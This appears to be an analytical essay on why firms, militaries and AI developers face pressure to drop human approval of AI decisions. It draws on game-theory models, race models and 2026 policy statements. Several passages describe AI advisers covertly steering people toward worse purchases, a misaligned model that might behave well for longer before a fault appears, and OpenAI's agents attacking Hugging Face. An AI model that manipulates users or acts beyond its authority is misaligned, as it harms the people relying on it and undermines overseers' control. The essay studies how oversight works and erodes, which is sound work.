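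A different experiment did test bad advice, when Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisers for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers secretly meant to promote a worse option raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. A purchasing manager with a budget to protect would probably be more careful, but couldn't rely on noticing bad advice.

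KIberblick reports two remedies from the researchers: the agent can give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. The agent had given its view first in 77% of the decisions. If B's manager had to write down how many parts the firm needs before seeing the AI's figure, an order for six years' worth would stand out. Writing down his own figure takes longer than clicking "approve", which is another reason to require it only for important orders.

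### How approval becomes a formality

People who do check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others, so a firm can't judge how well its approvers are doing by asking how confident they are.

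Human reviewers sometimes skip the checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent to take a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were likelier to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked them, and got less done. A company that pays its approvers by the number of orders they clear will get approvers who clear more orders but are likelier to let bad ones through.

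The problem will get worse with time if Mitchell and colleagues are right that AI erodes its overseers' skills. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong. Selective oversight could make this worse, because B's manager would see only the hardest tenth of orders and none of the easy ones that taught him the trade.

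Limited evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's own skills. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to PPC Land's *ai coding tools could be stealing tomorrows expertise while boosting todays productivity*, those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the AI for explanations, instead of having it do the work, avoided the loss. The Transmitter reports that in a study of 50 people who read mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at spotting difficult cancers when software marked the images for them. But six readers is a very small sample, and a quiz taken straight after a lesson measures learning rather than how an experienced manager's skills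 decline over five years. To the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act.

They also suggest ways to slow the decline, such as rotating overseers and having them do some of the work without AI. Planting errors looks particularly useful, because it tests whether sign-off works at all. If the manager reviews ten orders a day and 1% of them are bad, he sees a bad one about once every two working weeks, which is too rare to keep him alert. One planted error a day would give him practice and add only about a tenth to his reviewing. After 20 days, B could also estimate roughly what share of errors he catches. If he had caught 16 of the 20 planted errors, his true catch rate would probably be between 58% and 92%. If he had caught four, B would know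 that his reviews were delaying orders and giving little protection.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop mainly to make a system look safe. They note that certain rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid the obligations that come with them by adding a person on paper. A could hire someone to approve every decision without reviewing it, and would keep most of its speed while looking much like B to its regulator.

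### Where nobody can wait

A missile that skims the waves may come over the horizon only about 20 kilometres from a ship. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 67 seconds, and at 800 metres a second in 25. Reading and approving a recommendation could take a captain most of that time, so guns such as the American Phalanx can track and fire at an incoming missile automatically. People decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and what the gun may shoot at.

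Those earlier decisions matter a great deal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemy missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. If an automatic system wrongly fires on one friendly flight in 10,000, it will shoot down about four aircraft in such a campaign. A ship alone at sea with missiles on the way should leave its guns on automatic, but a battery beneath a busy air corridor shouldn't unless it has some other protection against firing on its own side.

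Computer networks can fail as quickly. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Even a five-minute wait for a manager would have been too long. But the best immediate response is usually to disconnect infected machines from the rest of the network. A restrained rival can automate this, because people can review it afterwards and reconnect the machines if it was a false alarm. Attacking the computers that the intrusion came from could harm a bystander, such as a hospital whose systems the intruder has hijacked. That decision can usually wait for a person once the defender has isolated its own network.

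So urgency alone doesn't give A much of an advantage, since B can plan for most emergencies and let its AI act within limits. A gains most when a decision is important, urgent, hard to reverse and too unusual for anyone to have set a limit beforehand. For example, a bankrupt competitor might offer its entire stock to whoever pays £3 million within the hour. A's AI can accept while B's manager is still on a train. But the stock might be a bargain or it might be counterfeit, and A's AI would have no record of similar deals to judge by.

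## How strong is the pressure on restrained rivals to follow?

If firm A's AI buys a bankrupt competitor's stock within the hour, firm B, which keeps a human manager in charge, has lost one deal. B's owner then has to decide whether A will win enough such deals to make keeping the manager a mistake. That depends on the size of A's advantage, what the owner expects A to do next, and how both firms would fare if neither kept a manager.

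### Two kinds of game

Suppose two rivals each earn £1 million a year while both keep human sign-off. If only one delegates fully, it takes £300,000 of profit from the other but loses £100,000 to errors and exploitation. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each still loses £100,000.

| | B keeps sign-off | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps sign-off | A £1.0m, B £1.0m | A £0.7m, B £1.2m |
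| A delegates | A £1.2m, B £0.7m | A £0.9m, B £0.9m |

B earns £200,000 more by delegating, whatever A does. The same is true of A, so both delegate and each ends up £100,000 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from A not to delegate wouldn't change B's choice, because B would do better by delegating even if it believed the promise. A fine of more than £200,000 a year for delegating would remove the incentive, if a regulator could enforce it.

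Suppose that banks and insurers charge a firm an extra £250,000 a year if it is the only one with no person accountable for its decisions, and drop the charge once every distributor works that way. A lone delegator then earns £950,000, so neither firm gains by delegating first. If A delegates anyway, B still does better by following (£900,000 instead of £700,000). This is a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Restraint is stable as long as each firm expects the other to remain restrained.

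With these numbers, B should delegate even if it expects A to hold back, as long as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will delegate. Restraint is harder to trust in a larger group. If B has ten rivals and each independently has a 5% chance of delegating, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, though one delegating rival out of ten would take less of B's business than a sole rival would.

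With other numbers, there is no dilemma. If errors and exploitation cost more than £300,000, B should keep its manager even if A doesn't. If delegation saves more in salaries than it costs in errors, both firms gain from it and B should copy A.

B can also delegate some decisions and keep others. Suppose the routine nine-tenths of orders account for £270,000 of the £300,000 gain and £10,000 of the £100,000 in losses. B should delegate those whatever A does. Delegating the other tenth would gain £30,000 and lose £90,000, so B should keep its manager for them. But if many of the big decisions are also races, like the one-hour sale, delegating that tenth might gain £150,000, and B would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The pressure to give up the last approvals therefore depends on how often a decision is both important and urgent.

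### One delegator against everyone else

A could be ahead of each rival separately and still be weaker than all of them together. Suppose power equals resources multiplied by speed. An actor with a share x of the world's resources then matches all the others when xR = 1 − x, which gives

x = 1/(1 + R)

An actor with 5% of resources needs an R of 19. One with 0.1%, far more than most companies have, needs an R of 999. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would need an R of 3.

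The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Some rivals may stay neutral. In a battle, numbers may also count for more than speed. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War that when both armies can concentrate their fire, fighting strength grows with the square of an army's size but only in proportion to each soldier's effectiveness. The shares an actor needs to match its opponents are then as follows:

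| Speed ratio (R) | All others unite | Half the others' resources stay out | All unite and Lanchester's law holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 38% | 24% | 44% |
| 2.9 | 26% | 15% | 37% |
| 10.9 | 8% | 4% | 23% |
| 19 | 5% | 3% | 19% |

These shares would only make an actor as strong as everyone else combined. To be three times as strong, it would need 51% of resources at an R of 2.9 and 22% at an R of 10.9.

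The model also leaves out errors and exploitation, which would hurt the delegator. It applies R to everything an actor owns, though faster decisions don't enlarge a stock of missiles. If speed multiplied only half of the delegator's resources, the share of the world's resources it needed at an R of 10.9 would rise from 8% to 14%. If the others drop their approval rules too, R falls to 1 and the delegator needs half the world's resources. The model also omits a possible advantage for the delegator, whose speed might help it accumulate more resources before the others unite.

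### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

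A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three cases: when teams know nobody's capability, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

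| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in this setting so do more teams. Surprisingly, so does knowing every team's capability. When capabilities are public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, who stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety level falls to the size of the lead divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead settles for a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader who is 1 or more ahead can be completely safe. Teams that don't know where they stand can't tell when a small cut in safety would win the race, so they have less reason to make one.

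In the last row, where skill matters little and the teams are less hostile, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead can be more careful.

If human sign-off is one of the precautions, the model suggests that close and hostile rivals will drop it, and that publishing capability figures, as OpenAI did with its pretraining loss, could speed this up. But the model assumes a single finish line, and each team chooses its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others. It also deals with information about capability. Proof that one actor still has a human manager is a different kind of information, and in a stag hunt it would make its rival less likely to delegate decisions to AI.

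### Could a rival use the same strategy?

The calculation of resource shares assumes that speed is the delegator's only advantage. Paul Christiano examined a related idea in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy AI systems with their own goals could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could use one that works about as well. If the assumption is true, people who have AI that serves them and start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

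The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The proof shows that the first player has a strategy at least as good as the second player's, but not that copying an opponent's moves is a good idea.

If the assumption holds for the two distributors, B can keep its market share by having its AI do whatever A's does. Christiano treated the assumption as a useful starting point and listed many ways it could fail. Three objections matter most for a rival that keeps humans in charge.

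Human sign-off limits which strategies B can use. If an AI's best plan is too subtle for B's manager to understand, A's AI carries it out while B's manager rejects it. Christiano responds that people could give their AI broad aims, such as gaining resources while leaving them in control, and use other AI systems to help judge its plans. That could work, but B's manager would then be approving plans based on an AI's assessment, which brings B much closer to full delegation.

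A rival can copy a strategy only if the rival survives its first use. If an actor disables every opponent's computers in one night, those opponents will be unable to do the same in return.

Finally, the proof assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of conflicts that could destroy both. Suppose two equally strong states face a crisis. B, which moves first, values winning at 3, losing to A at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. A values winning at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. Either can force a showdown that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both are destroyed. If neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If B neither forces a showdown nor gives in, A will force one, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. For B, waiting is therefore worth 1.2, forcing a showdown first is worth 1.8 and giving in is worth 2, so it gives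 in. B has the same resources as A but loses because it fears disaster more, and that fear is probably why it kept people in charge.

### When waiting is safe

B can keep its manager while it watches A, and drop the approval rule only if A does. If B needs T months to notice and respond, it falls behind by T(1 − 1/R) months, the same formula as for a developer that hesitates.

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are in this position, and B takes two months to notice and one more to switch. B ends up 1.1 months behind if R is 1.6 and 2.7 months behind if R is 10.9. If capability doubles every four months, A's models would then be 1.2 times as capable as B's in the first case and 1.6 times in the second. B would lose some customers but could carry on. If capability doubled every week, A's models would be about 30 times as capable in the first case and more than 3,000 times in the second, and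 B's decision to follow might come too late to matter. So waiting is safe only if B can notice and respond before A can do something that B can't undo.

If B has time to wait, waiting also has a benefit. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model both distributors use has a fault that would ruin a firm within a year of full delegation, at a cost of £10 million. By waiting a year, B loses £300,000 to A but avoids an expected loss of £1 million. This assumes the fault appears at A within that year, and a misaligned model might behave well for longer.

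B can shorten the delay by preparing. Its AI could record what it would decide on every order while the manager's decisions are still the ones carried out. B would learn how often the AI would have been wrong and how much faster orders would have gone through, and could switch over in an afternoon.

Noticing that a rival has delegated is harder, because outsiders can rarely see who approves a decision. B may have to infer it from A's behaviour, such as orders that arrive seconds after a fire at three in the morning. A may also mistake B's preparations to delegate for delegation itself. If each firm has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has delegated, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them will do so within a year. A distributor that discovers its mistake can limit the harm by restoring its approval rule, which is easy to do, but a state that has responded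 with an attack can't undo it.

### What governments and AI companies believe

A restrained rival will act on the advantage it thinks an actor would gain by handing its decisions to AI, which may be very different from the real one. Suppose the actor that does this has 10% of the world's resources. If its rivals believe it gets 10.9 times as much power from each unit of resources as they do, they will think it can outmatch all of them together. If the real figure is 1.6, it has less than a fifth of their combined power.

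In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) described military AI as a race and concluded, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It told officials to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. One of its projects is to build AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

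None of this orders commanders to stop approving attacks, and a military that keeps human sign-off could also adopt new models within a month. But the strategy lists testing and certification among the things that can block progress, and it requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI and complete their cycles. An officer who must report those figures has a reason to see a careful approver as a delay. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That criticism is slightly overstated, since the department also ordered measures of AI's effect on missions.

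Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. At the current rate of doubling, that would make American models 8 to 64 times as capable as Chinese ones. The paper also argues that a near-tie would be dangerous, because companies in both countries would release models without enough safety testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. This agrees with the race model, in which a leader far enough ahead can take precautions without losing the race.

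The lead Anthropic wants would come from chips, so a country could have it and keep people in charge. But Anthropic also warns that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by using it more quickly and widely, which is an argument against slow approvals. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If that is right, waiting is safer, and falling a few months behind is less serious, than the race model implies.

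Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down, because AI was getting better at building its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a deal that includes China.

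Of the three steps, Anthropic committed to only the evaluators without waiting for others. This step slows a company the least, and it makes the other two easier because evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether people are still in charge. Anthropic had already explained why it wouldn't stop alone. In a comment on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the company wants.

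*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Signing is easy, so the statement doesn't prove that the companies would slow down if others did. It could still help if the companies are in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would also need penalties for breaking an agreement.

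However, the companies' forecasts suggest that the pressure to follow is strong. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to remove people from AI research completely between 2027 and 2028. A company that expects its competitors to do this is well past the 20% threshold in the earlier example.

### Is fear the main cause?

Some critics think the race narrative causes much of the pressure it describes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too, and how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine.

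China's likely reaction is the most serious of these problems. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He also argues that the United States should be ready to threaten China with throttling if it refuses a mutual deal to pace AI. An American lead of 24 months might let American companies be careful, but it would give China strong reason to drop its own precautions.

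In a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, fear can still produce a race that nobody wanted. Each side delegates because it expects the other to, and each then sees its expectation confirmed. In the late 1950s, for example, many American officials and politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped to correct this, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 of them, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built more than that.

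Better information can therefore remove a mistaken fear without ending the race that the fear started. It is more likely to end the race if it comes early, before budgets and careers depend on the race continuing.

But fear probably isn't the whole explanation. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames competition for customers and investors, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow down, is currently winning. A company competing this way loses sales to a faster rival whether or not it fears that rival. Karpf's remedy is regulation that changes what is profitable, much like the £200,000 fine for the two distributors. He also notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, which is easier to explain if they would rather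 slow down together than race.

Restraint can also bring commercial rewards. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Amodei is praising the company he runs, but he describes a real way to change companies' incentives. If enough good engineers prefer to work where people stay in charge, a company that hands everything to AI loses some of the staff it still needs. This effect will weaken as AI takes over the engineers' work.

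So far the American government has mostly left technology companies to restrain themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms of a September 2026 White House accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The leaders of six large technology companies signed it, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei notes that the accord also favoured outside evaluators, and that the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop a false alarm from setting off a race, but neither country could use it to check whether the other still keeps people in charge.
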